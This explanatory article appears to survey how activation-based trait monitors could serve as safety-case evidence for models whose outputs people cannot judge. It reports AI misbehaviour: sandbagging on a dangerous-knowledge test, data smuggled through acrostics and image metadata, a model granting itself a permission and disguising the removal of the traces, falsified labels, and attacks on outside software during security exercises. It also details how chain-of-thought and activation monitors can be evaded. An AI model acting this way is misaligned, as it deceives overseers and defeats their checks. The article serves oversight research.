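# Monitoring a model's traits through its activations as safety-case evidence when people cannot judge its outputs

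## What must a safety case show when people cannot judge a model's outputs?

A trait monitor checks whether a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, still has the tendencies it used to have, such as honesty or power-seeking. It measures the model's activations, which are numbers inside the model as it works, and compares them with the same measurements from an earlier version. People usually check a model in a simpler way, by judging its outputs. They can't do this when the work is too advanced for them, and trait monitoring is one possible replacement.

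A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers that do arithmetic on it. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. These numbers result from training rather than from anyone's choice. In training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the model so that it does better at its tasks. Developers save copies of the model as training goes on, called checkpoints. Two checkpoints of the same model can differ in their habits as well as their abilities.

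A trait is a lasting tendency in a model's behaviour, such as flattery. We use "values" more narrowly to mean what a model tends to pursue or refuse, whether or not it cares about anything. Value drift is a change in those tendencies relative to a reference checkpoint that people examined and accepted.

Claims about drift would be used in a safety case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting, whether in training or in use. A safety case consists of a claim about only that system in that setting, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence, if sound, supports the claim. The evidence may include experiments, mathematics, facts about the company and the setting, and the failure of a well-motivated "red team" to break the safeguards.

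People tend to leave out a safety case's argument, the reasoning that connects its evidence to its claims. Safety cases are much older than modern AI (the British nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965), and in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare the AI versions unfavourably with the older tradition. One of their examples is a published framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between. A safety case that supported the claim "this model's values have not drifted" with only a flat monitor reading would lack the same reasoning. Feakins, Habli and Morgan also insist that a safety case covers a system's whole life, from the start of development to decommissioning. For values, that means keeping a record of what developers examined, when they examined it, and what training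 came afterwards.

A safety case need not address a model's values if it can show that the model is incapable of the harm in question. When AISI set out its programme in 2024, it held that capability tests were enough because existing models lacked the capabilities for harms such as irreversible loss of human control. Incapability is becoming harder to show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still begins by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it also makes claims about what the models are disposed to do. One is that severe, pervasive and so far unknown misalignment (the pursuit of aims that developers and users did not intend) is very unlikely.

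### When a grade stops being evidence

A model is hard to evaluate when people cannot reliably tell good outputs from bad ones on the tasks that matter. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* describes how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system. Over eight days, more than 1,000 agents, each an instance of the model working by itself, wrote, tested and reviewed the code. The system boots, which is easy to check. It is much harder to check whether some obscure routine contains a weakness that would let an outsider in, and harder still to tell whether such a weakness was accidental or deliberate. Human reviewers can sample the code, but they can hardly read all of it closely enough to find a well-hidden flaw.

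Even a large output can be easy to judge if a computer can check it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the same model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means it rewrote the proof in a language that lets a computer check every step, so people can trust it without reading it. A model may therefore be easy to evaluate on one task and very hard to evaluate on another, depending on what checks exist. Most research has no such checker. Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, solves a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks that each represent about a month of unpublished academic work. This is Anthropic's own result, which the evaluator METR relayed in a summary that thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. An expert might have to redo much of such a task to know whether the model did it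 in good faith.

A grade is evidence about a model's values only to the extent that a model with good values and a model with bad ones would get different grades. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a reviewer passes 95% of honest work and 10% of subtly sabotaged work. A pass then multiplies the odds that the work was honest by 9.5. If the work gets harder and the same reviewer still passes 95% of honest work but now passes 90% of sabotaged work, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.06. Reviewing more work would not reliably make up the loss. A hundred passes would multiply the odds by more than 200 if they were independent, but the reviewer misses the same kind of flaw every time, and a model capable enough to write the code may well be capable enough to predict which kind.

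Even an answer key does not always help, because a model that gives wrong answers on purpose can look like one that knows less. OpenAI instructed its models to do badly on purpose, or "sandbag", on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The company then deleted the instruction from the record and gave the rest to the first layer of its production monitoring system, which caught close to none of the sandbagging.

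### The no-drift argument

If people cannot judge the current model by its work, they may be able to reach it from a model they could judge. The argument has two premises:

1. People examined a reference checkpoint on work they could still judge, and found its values acceptable.
2. Nothing that matters in its values has changed since.

Therefore the current model's values are acceptable too, though nobody can grade what it now produces.

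The reference checkpoint must have behaved as it normally would during the examination. This is hard to be sure of, because models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose results OpenAI published, found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples at one high setting of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. Anthropic used readings of Mythos 5.2's internals and found that awareness of being tested shaped some concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) complains with some justification, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, that the company says little about in which direction, or how far, the awareness changed those choices. According to Help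 Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic says the model's suspicions make its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

If the reference checkpoint behaved well only because it was being tested, even a perfect drift monitor that found no change would show only that the current model is as untrustworthy as the reference. An older, weaker reference may be less able to recognise tests, and people can judge more of its work. But the second premise must then hold across the additional training between that reference and the model in use.

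However thoroughly the reference checkpoint is examined, a later model with the same values can still pose a greater risk. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line, as its best-aligned model to date and probably its greatest alignment-related risk. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* relays the company's comparison with mountain guides, in which careful, experienced guides take their clients to more dangerous places. A slight readiness to cut corners may be tolerable in a model that drafts emails but not in one that maintains a power grid. Whoever accepts the reference checkpoint must therefore find its values acceptable for the later model's abilities and use.

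Supporting the second premise, that nothing important has changed, requires a measurement other than a grade. The measurement must work on tasks whose results nobody can judge, and it must respond to the changes that matter. It must also mean the same thing at both checkpoints, because otherwise the two measurements cannot be compared.

Anthropic already argues in roughly this form. One sub-claim in its August 2026 report rests on experience with the company's prior models, although others rest on the training process and on a fresh assessment. For Mythos 5.2, the company then argued by "delta", going through its numbered claims and stating what had changed. According to thezvi, gains in capability weakened several claims, the company judged that its conclusions still held, and five claims were unchanged. The commentator likes the format but fears that it will sustain arguments "past their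 point of credulity", as reviewers dismiss one marginal change after another. This fear is reasonable, because ten changes that are each too small to worry anyone can add up to one that nobody would have accepted. Developers can guard against this by comparing each new checkpoint with the original reference, not just with its immediate predecessor. The drawback is that the models being compared will have less and less in common.

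### Written reasoning as a substitute

Current models write out a chain of thought, a working text that they produce before the answer. This text is easier to read than a model's internals, so people can check it first. A reader who cannot judge an operating system may still be able to judge a sentence in which the model proposes to leave a security hole in it. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to attack a planted decoy and said nothing about monitoring, a second model reading only the chain of thought caught every successful attack.

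Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters, and models are writing down less of it. The blog monkfrom.earth quotes Anthropic as saying, in its April 2026 description of Mythos Preview, that stronger reasoning within a single forward pass (one run through the layers to produce one token) makes it more plausible that misaligned strategic thinking would leave no legible trace. In tests where Mythos Preview continued compromising actions, its visible reasoning did not match its actions 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. These percentages cover only the bad cases, which are the ones a safety case must address. A model that can work through more of a problem without writing anything down also has more scope for covert work. thezvi reports that Anthropic found stronger covert capabilities in Mythos 5.2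 than before, though the company judged them too weak to overturn its argument.

OpenAI published more numbers. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol; the first two rows come from AISI's testers.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of competition maths problem solved half the time with no written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Samples that obeyed an instruction about how to reason | 48% | 93% |
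| The same kind of obedience in OpenAI's test, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Sandbagged WMDP answers that a reader of the reasoning caught, with the model under orders to evade detection | nearly 100% | under 11% |

The result in the first row may be somewhat too high, since some of the problems could have been in the training data. The instructions in the rows on obedience are about the chain of thought itself, for example to use only lowercase, avoid certain words, or think about something else. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to identify a historical figure without reasoning about the question, it filled its chain of thought with descriptions of a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, and still gave the right answer. A chain of thought that a model can control this freely is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer. A model may also change its chain of thought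 without being told to. In the decoy experiment, the model wrote a much shorter one when told only that a monitor would read it, and some successful attacks came with no chain of thought.

OpenAI found no sign that GPT-6 Astra can hide long reasoning inside innocent text. Testers asked it to secretly solve mathematics problems that take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens while it did ordinary programming, and a monitor that could read everything always noticed. Most of the lost visibility also returned when the model wrote at length, and most of the evasion happened under instruction. Tasks that need long reasoning therefore still tend to be visible, but drift in values may not need long reasoning. Choosing the slightly worse of two designs, or deciding not to mention a doubt, takes much less thought than a thirty-minute mathematics problem.

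Monitoring activations could help when people cannot judge outputs, because activations exist at every token, whether or not the model writes down its reasons, and researchers can compare two checkpoints' activations on the same text without grading any outputs. OpenAI names activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating. Transformer describes a case in which an early version of Mythos Preview inserted code to give itself a permission it should not have had, then removed the traces with a comment that made the removal look like tidying. Internal representations that researchers had associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time, and a tool that translates activations into words rendered the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". The case shows that activations can reveal what a comment disguises, but people could also read the code and see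 what had happened, so it does not test whether such readings are reliable when nobody can confirm them. It also concerns a single act, whereas drift is a change in what a model generally does.

### Values, skill, style and role

A change in a monitor's measurements does not necessarily mean that the model's values have changed. Training also alters what a model can do, how it words things, and how readily it plays a role that a prompt or setting suggests, and any of these changes can affect the measurements. OpenAI's tests of monitoring, which used text rather than activations, contain good examples of such changes being confused with changes in values.

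In one test, the models were told to smuggle out confidential figures while doing an ordinary task. A monitor that saw only actions caught GPT-6 Astra more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, because GPT-6 Astra put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments while GPT-5.6 Sol used acrostics and image metadata. The newer model hid the figures less well, but its intent to hide them was no weaker, so the higher catch rate was not evidence of progress. In a set of impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing a constraint, while GPT-6 Astra described much the same workaround as ordinary tidy programming. A measure tuned to detect talk of rule-breaking would have scored this euphemism as an improvement.

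It is harder to tell whether a model is playing a role. AISI's testers put GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises with internet access apparently left on by accident. The model attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly prohibited using it. In its reasoning, it often considered that the whole environment might be fake, and the testers could not say how much this affected its behavior. The attacks reveal a good deal about what the model would do outside a simulation if it would attack regardless, but less if it attacks only when it correctly recognizes a simulation and is playing along.

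Investigators can sometimes isolate one of these factors by holding the rest fixed. Apollo gave both models a data-labelling task in a simulated research project. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, GPT-6 Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. It could evidently do the labelling honestly, so its few falsifications look more like choices than failures of skill, and the comparison comes closer to measuring values than most do. Apollo's warning about test awareness still applies. The comparison also depended on knowing the true labels. Nobody has these for hard-to-evaluate work, so a trait monitor has to make the same distinction from activations alone.

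## How is a trait read from a model's activations?

To monitor a trait, researchers find a direction in the model's activations that represents it, then measure how far each later checkpoint has moved along that direction. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) describe a complete method in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They designed it to catch emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned four small open models, training the finished models a little further on a new dataset.

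They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and confidence. The first three are a common summary of what a good assistant should be, and safety researchers have studied the other four as possible sources of danger.

### From opposed instructions to a direction

For each trait, the team wrote five system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation) that express the trait and five that contradict it. One prompt for harmlessness begins "You are a safe and harmless assistant", and an opposing prompt includes "You do not consider safety or ethics." The team paired every prompt with the same 30 user questions, such as whether to invest all one's savings in cryptocurrency. For each pair, they recorded the activation at one layer and at the last token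 of the input, just before the model's reply. This gave 150 activations for the prompts that express the trait and 150 for those that contradict it.

The trait direction is the normalised difference between the two averages:

d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

h⁺ is the average activation under the prompts that express the trait, and h⁻ is the average under the prompts that contradict it. The bars denote a vector's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by this length gives d a length of 1 without changing its direction. Both sets of prompts use the same questions, so the subtraction removes most of what the questions contribute and leaves what the instructions changed. According to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the 2025 work on persona vectors takes the same kind of difference but averages over the tokens of the model's response.

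The instructions change more than the trait. Prompting a model to be safe also raises the topic of safety, and the activation at the last token may partly reflect that topic. Prompts for the opposite of a trait can also bring in other traits. One of the prompts against power-seeking describes the model as "fully corrigible and deferential to human oversight", so the power-seeking direction is bound to be partly the reverse of a corrigibility direction.

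The overlap between two directions can be measured by their cosine, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Ignoring sign, the average cosine between pairs of the seven directions ranged from 0.24 in Qwen to 0.42 in Gemma, and the largest was 0.66. If two directions have a cosine of −0.5, a model that moves 0.6 down one also moves 0.3 up the other, unless it moves in some other way that offsets this. Nghiem and colleagues therefore describe the seven traits as a joint coordinate system and not as separate gauges. A developer who reported from such a monitor that "power-seeking has risen" would be claiming too much, because the reading could have risen through a change in another trait.

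The direction found for a trait also depends on how the prompts are worded. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased all 70 prompts, the new directions had an average cosine of 0.88 with the old ones, but the cosine for the power-seeking direction in Qwen was only 0.65, an angle of nearly 50 degrees. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares two difference-of-means vectors for the same property, roughly whether a model's written reasoning admits what influenced its answer. Their cosine was 0.80 in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, but 0.26 in a smaller Gemma and −0.01 in a Qwen model. "The honesty direction" is therefore not well defined without the prompts, the layer and the token position, and a safety case that relies on such a direction should state all three.

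Nghiem and colleagues chose the layer by steering. They added a candidate direction to the activations or subtracted it, and observed how the model's answers changed on 20 new prompts per trait. In blind comparisons, a second model, GPT-5-mini, judged which answer in each pair showed more of the trait. An expected result scored 1, a tie 0.5, and a reversed or incoherent result 0. For each model, they picked a layer where steering had a strong effect and the text still made sense. This was layer 14 in LLaMA and Mistral, 16 in Qwen and 21 in Gemma.

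Steering tests whether changing a model's activations along a direction changes its behaviour. If it does, the direction is more than a by-product of the prompt's wording. A direction with no effect would score about 0.5. LLaMA scored 0.689, but Mistral scored only 0.521, with a confidence interval from 0.473 to 0.568, so there is little evidence that the directions control Mistral's behaviour. They could still be useful for detecting drift, but the evidence that they represent the traits would then be correlational.

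### Measuring a checkpoint

The directions come from the starting model only, and the team kept them fixed from then on. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the current checkpoint: 25 each on technical, ethical, emotional and casual subjects, and 15 that put some pressure on the model, for example by insisting that it agree. None mentions the traits. They recorded the activation at the same layer and the last input token, and averaged over the prompts to get one list of numbers, h. The projection onto a trait direction is

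s = h · d

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The monitor's reading is the change Δs, which is s at the checkpoint minus s in the starting model. The model writes no answers during any of this, so nobody has to grade them.

Suppose activations had only three numbers, the honesty direction were d = (1, 0, 0), and training moved the average activation from (1.0, 0.5, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.9, 0.2). The projection onto d falls from 1.0 to 0.4, so the monitor's reading is −0.6. Dividing by the length of the starting activation, √(1.0² + 0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.14, gives a normalised reading of about −0.53.

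The second coordinate's rise of 0.4 has no effect on the reading, even though it may have changed the model's behaviour. Changes that do affect the reading can also cancel each other out. With the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the same movement would give a reading of only −0.04 before normalising, because the fall in the first coordinate nearly balances the rise in the second. An activation in LLaMA or Mistral has 4,096 numbers, so seven directions leave at least 4,089 dimensions in which the activation can change without affecting any of the readings.

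The team divided by the activation's length because typical lengths differ by a factor of about 80 across the four models, so a raw change of −0.6 might be large in one model and negligible in another. Within one model, the division only rescales the readings. It always uses the starting model's length, so it does not correct for changes in scale during training. If training made every activation 10% longer without changing its direction, each projection would also grow by 10%, and the monitor would report drift.

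The seven changes together form a drift vector. Nghiem and colleagues trained a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, to predict the share of misaligned answers from this vector. They fitted it to checkpoints from earlier training runs, whose answers to open-ended questions GPT-4o had graded. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted share exceeds 6%. In the main test, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints.

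Calibration therefore still relies on grades of the model's behaviour. This is not a problem for small chat models, whose bad advice is easy to recognise. The developer of a hard-to-evaluate model would have to calibrate on behaviour that people or other models can still judge, then assume that the same pattern of readings signals danger in work they can't judge.

### Supervised probes and sparse autoencoders

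A supervised probe learns from labelled examples instead of opposed instructions. The simplest is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For a longer text, the version in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages this sum over all the tokens:

f = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ

where w is the list of weights, xⱼ is the activation at token j, and n is the number of tokens. This is the same arithmetic as a trait projection. In fact *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) counts a comparison with the average activations of two classes as a kind of probe. The usual linear probe differs in where its weights come from: a training procedure adjusts them until the score separates the labelled examples as well as possible. It will exploit any difference that helps, including accidental ones.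 If all the dishonest examples were long, the result could be a detector of length.

The accuracy of the labels therefore matters a great deal. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built what they believe is the largest dataset of its kind, with 163,016 transcripts. They labelled each one by whether the model's final reply asserts something it must know to be false. Most transcripts start from existing material, such as a chat whose answer is already known to be truthful or deceptive. The team added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes-or-no reply, so the correct label follows from the existing material and the reply. They balanced the dataset between honest and false replies and controlled for length and number of messages. In a check by Claude Fable 5, about 0.74% of the labels appeared to be wrong.

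Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes take activations from six layers and output a score from 0 to 1 for a single reply. A drift monitor has to assess the whole model, so a developer would have to run the probe on the same material at both checkpoints and compare the scores. The probes are also limited to falsehoods as the researchers define them. They are not designed to detect statements that are true but misleading, which a model with bad values could use to do plenty of harm.

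*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between choosing a concept and looking for it in the network, as with probes and trait directions, and taking the network apart before describing the pieces. Sparse autoencoders take the second approach. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few entries, called features, in a very large dictionary. People label the features after the autoencoder has learned them. For each activation, the autoencoder produces a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Of the 131,000 features available for one Llama model, only 64 are active at a time.

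In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used such dictionaries to find what changes in a model during emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on subtly harmful advice and another on sound advice in the same field, ran both on 44 prompts likely to bring out misaligned answers, and took the difference between their average feature strengths. The copy trained on sound advice is a better baseline here than the starting model, because changes that come only from training on medicine or law should cancel out.

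The features start out with only numbers, and people name them afterwards. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers looked up the texts that most strongly activated feature 10 in GPT-4o. They found quotations from morally questionable characters and, in chat data, prompts that tried to get the model to play a character without its usual rules. They named it the "toxic persona" feature. Vetter and colleagues took feature descriptions from a public database or had GPT-5-mini write them, then sorted through the 200 features that had risen most and the 200 that had fallen most.

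Most of these features concerned things unrelated to alignment, such as the structure of a conversation or the presence of a particular token. The team kept about 30 candidates per model, and only 20% of them caused misalignment when used for steering. How much a feature had shifted did not predict whether steering with it would work, so a large change in a feature with an alarming name is weak evidence by itself. But a sparse autoencoder can pick up a change that nobody thought to look for, like the rise in the second coordinate of the three-number example. Someone must still recognise what the feature means, which becomes harder as the model's concepts become less familiar.

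### What the projection assumes

Reading a trait's value from a projection assumes that the trait is roughly linear. This means that the model has more or less of the trait along a single direction, and that a step of a given size along it changes the trait by about the same amount wherever the model starts. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) relies directly on this assumption to place a model on a personality scale from 0 to 100 by interpolating along a trait axis. Successful steering is some evidence for the assumption.

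A trait may have more than one direction. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model that stores cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as a metaphor in different places, and suggests that ethical reasoning may be more likely to be split in this way. The study of chain-of-thought faithfulness found that vectors obtained by optimisation were almost exactly at right angles to the difference-of-means vectors, yet steering with them had comparable effects on behaviour. If several directions can produce the same behaviour, a monitor that tracks one of them may miss drift along another.

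Even if each trait is represented linearly, harm may not be a linear function of the traits. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced their random forest with a linear formula, the formula missed 16.6% of the dangerous checkpoints. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports moderate to high correlations between a fitted direction and how evil a fine-tuned model's answers are, but concedes that the underlying structure may not be linear. A linear approximation looks workable for monitoring, but nobody has yet bounded its errors.

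The recipe also assumes that a model's activations shift in the same direction when it plays a dishonest assistant on request as when training has made it dishonest. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Training data that pushed a model's activations further along an "evil" persona vector also made the model express the trait more strongly.

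Other results suggest that instructed lying is a poor guide to what activations at the last prompt token reveal about lying in general. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that a Llama model told under instruction with lies it told because a scenario gave it an incentive. Over the response tokens, the directions for the two kinds of lie had a cosine of about 0.5 for fabrication and slightly less for omission, so they share a substantial component. At the last prompt token, where Nghiem and colleagues take their readings, the cosines were 0.05 and 0.01, close to chance. This doesn't rule out their method, because an unchanged model may decide to lie only once it begins to answer, whereas training could leave a model inclined to dishonesty before every answer.

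Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found a related gap when they tested whether a model that plays a historical figure starts to represent that figure's false beliefs as true. Their probes scored statements on a scale where the average falsehood is 0 and the average truth is 1. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the score of the figure's false beliefs by only 0.05, although the model played the part convincingly. Emergent misalignment raised the score of falsehoods about historical evil by 0.28. It also rotated the truth direction, which then had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original. These results concern truth, not honesty or power-seeking. Still, if playing a part and acquiring a disposition change activations this differently, a direction built from role-play might respond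 only weakly to the disposition.

Lie detectors offer a more direct test. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, and confirmed from the models' written reasoning that they held the belief. Two activation probes and a third detector, which uses the probabilities of the model's answers, had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that models were prompted to tell, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie. Guessing would score 0.50.

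Hollinsworth and colleagues later succeeded in the same setting. In one test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. The researchers' most flexible probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. It had learned almost entirely from artificial examples that a reader could tell were false from the text, so examples from models trained to lie do not seem to be necessary. But it had far more varied examples than five prompts per side can provide, and it was a small transformer that combines many tokens and layers, not a single direction. Its success therefore gives little support to the simple projection.

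Lastly, an average over neutral prompts must reflect the model's values. Both checkpoints are given the same undemanding questions, which makes the comparison fair, but drift may not appear equally across prompts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that the more a test prompt's activations overlap with those of the training prompts, the more similarly fine-tuning shifts them. Suppose a model's projection falls by 0.6 on five of the 115 prompts and does not change on the rest. The average falls by less than 0.03, which is easy to mistake for noise. A model that misbehaves only on a secret trigger might show no change, and Nghiem and colleagues say that their evaluation offers no guarantees about such backdoors.

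Questions about favourite music and lonely evenings are also very different from work like writing an operating system. A developer could instead run both checkpoints over records of the advanced work. But the two checkpoints are likely to differ most in skill on that work, so more of the change in their activations would be unrelated to values.

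## What drift have trait monitors caught?

Trait monitors have caught most of the drift that researchers deliberately produced in small models, as long as the new training resembled the runs used to calibrate the monitor. Nghiem and colleagues ran the most detailed test. Their seven-trait monitor predicts a checkpoint's share of misaligned answers and raises an alarm when the predicted share exceeds 6%.

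They calibrated it on four datasets: code with deliberate security holes, a mixture in which a few answers comply with harmful requests, bad medical advice, and ordinary maths problems as a harmless control. They then tested it on three others: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with negative associations. They trained four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, on each test dataset three times with different random seeds. That made 36 training runs with 13 checkpoints each, or 468 in total.

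The team asked each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment. Answers below 30 counted as misaligned, and a checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. By this measure, 217 of the 468 checkpoints were dangerous. The monitor missed four of them (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the other 251 (2.0%). Neighbouring checkpoints in a run resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 468 independent checkpoints would. When the team allowed for this by resampling whole runs, the 95% interval for the miss rate was 0.4% to 3.6%.

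Simpler detectors did worse on the same checkpoints:

| What the detector used | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait readings | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven directions fitted to drift in earlier runs | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the activation change, ignoring its direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss (the model's error on its training data) | 47.0% | 15.9% |

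Seven directions for unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9%, and seven random directions missed 43.9%, so the choice of traits matters. The comparison puts sparse autoencoders at a slight disadvantage, because the team trained very small ones, with 256 features, for a few seconds each.

The alarm came at or before the change in behaviour in 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, but it gave little early warning. In 16 of the 20 it came at the same checkpoint where the answers crossed 6%, and the average lead over all 24 runs was 0.4 training steps. The monitor mainly saves the work of asking and grading 72 questions at every checkpoint.

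### Is it detecting harm or just change?

Fine-tuning on any data moves a model's activations, so a monitor could score well by flagging any model whose activations have moved a lot. The main test only weakly rules this out, because the 12 runs that stayed harmless throughout were all on the number sequences, which hardly moved the activations.

A monitor needs more information than how far a model has drifted. In the calibration runs, 78.6% of the variation in the seven trait readings lay along a single axis, on which harmlessness and helpfulness fall while power-seeking rises. Two LLaMA runs had moved equally far along this axis, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, while the one trained on subtle misinformation did so 29.2% of the time. Their profiles across the seven traits differed, and the full monitor can use that difference. A detector that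 used only the main axis missed 18.9% of the dangerous checkpoints.

Nghiem and colleagues also ran a better control. They had GPT-4o write safety-conscious answers to the prompts in a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the reckless answers and another on the careful ones. In LLaMA, the careful answers moved the seven readings 72% as far as the reckless ones did, but the monitor's predicted share of misaligned answers was only 21% as high. Across all the checkpoints in this experiment, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones, but in Qwen it missed four of the eight dangerous ones. All the missed checkpoints were close to the threshold, with 6.06% to 8.33% misaligned answers. With 72 questions, only one or two answers separate such a checkpoint from a safe one.

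So the monitor responds to harmful content, at least for this kind of harm. The results also support the team's warning against treating the seven traits as separate measures. A detector using only the honesty reading missed 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints in the main test, although nobody had trained the models specifically to lie. A detector using harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking missed every dangerous LLaMA checkpoint. The best three-trait sets for LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen had no trait common to all three.

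### When the training differs from the calibration runs

The monitor has to be calibrated on models that have already become dangerous. When it was calibrated without bad medical advice and then tested on it, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints in LLaMA and all of them in Qwen and Gemma.

Unfamiliar subject matter was probably not the main reason. In a later analysis, the team withheld every dataset of harmful advice but kept the reckless sports answers for calibration, and the monitor missed only 7.6% of dangerous advice checkpoints. When they withheld the sports data as well, it missed 68.0%. That left the monitor with three dangerous checkpoints to calibrate on for LLaMA and none for Qwen or Gemma, and it missed every dangerous advice checkpoint in all three models. Mistral still had 65, from the code and compliance runs, and the monitor missed 1.9%. Examples of one kind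 of misbehaviour can evidently help to detect another. But a developer whose model has never visibly misbehaved would have to build model organisms, copies with a known fault, before the monitor could work.

The monitor can also fail on a model it wasn't calibrated on. The team applied the calibration from the four small models to two models with 14 billion parameters. The monitor missed no dangerous checkpoints in Phi-4 but missed all 55 in Qwen 14B, even though the calibration models included a smaller Qwen and no relative of Phi-4. Recalibrating on Qwen 14B's training runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%.

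The main experiments used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The monitor calibrated on LoRA missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints after full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. It still scored a dangerous checkpoint higher than a safe one about 93% of the time, but its readings levelled off within 10 training steps instead of about 60, and the old alarm threshold no longer fitted. Lowering the threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but the team could find that threshold only because they knew which checkpoints were dangerous. Rewording the prompts that define the traits also raised the miss rate, from 1.8% to 8.8% with the threshold unchanged.

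Longer training causes false alarms because harmless changes add up. After 626 steps on ordinary instruction data, a detector that used only the main axis wrongly flagged about 69% of checkpoints. To fix this, the team gave the detector the number of steps and the movement per step, and added a long harmless run to the calibration. The new version caught every dangerous checkpoint in long runs on risky financial advice, and wrongly flagged none in three models and 2.8% in Gemma. It did not use the seven separate readings that had worked so well in short runs. A version of the same classifier that kept them, along with the step count, flagged 95% of the harmless LLaMA checkpoints. Even 626 steps is a short run by the standards of a large developer.

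The last stress test is the most relevant to the no-drift argument, which depends on a sound reference checkpoint. The team started some runs from models that were already misaligned, and the original monitor never raised an alarm. After recalibration, with the threshold for a dangerous checkpoint raised to 20% misaligned answers, the monitor still missed 19% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 38% of safe ones.

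### Rising doses of harmful advice

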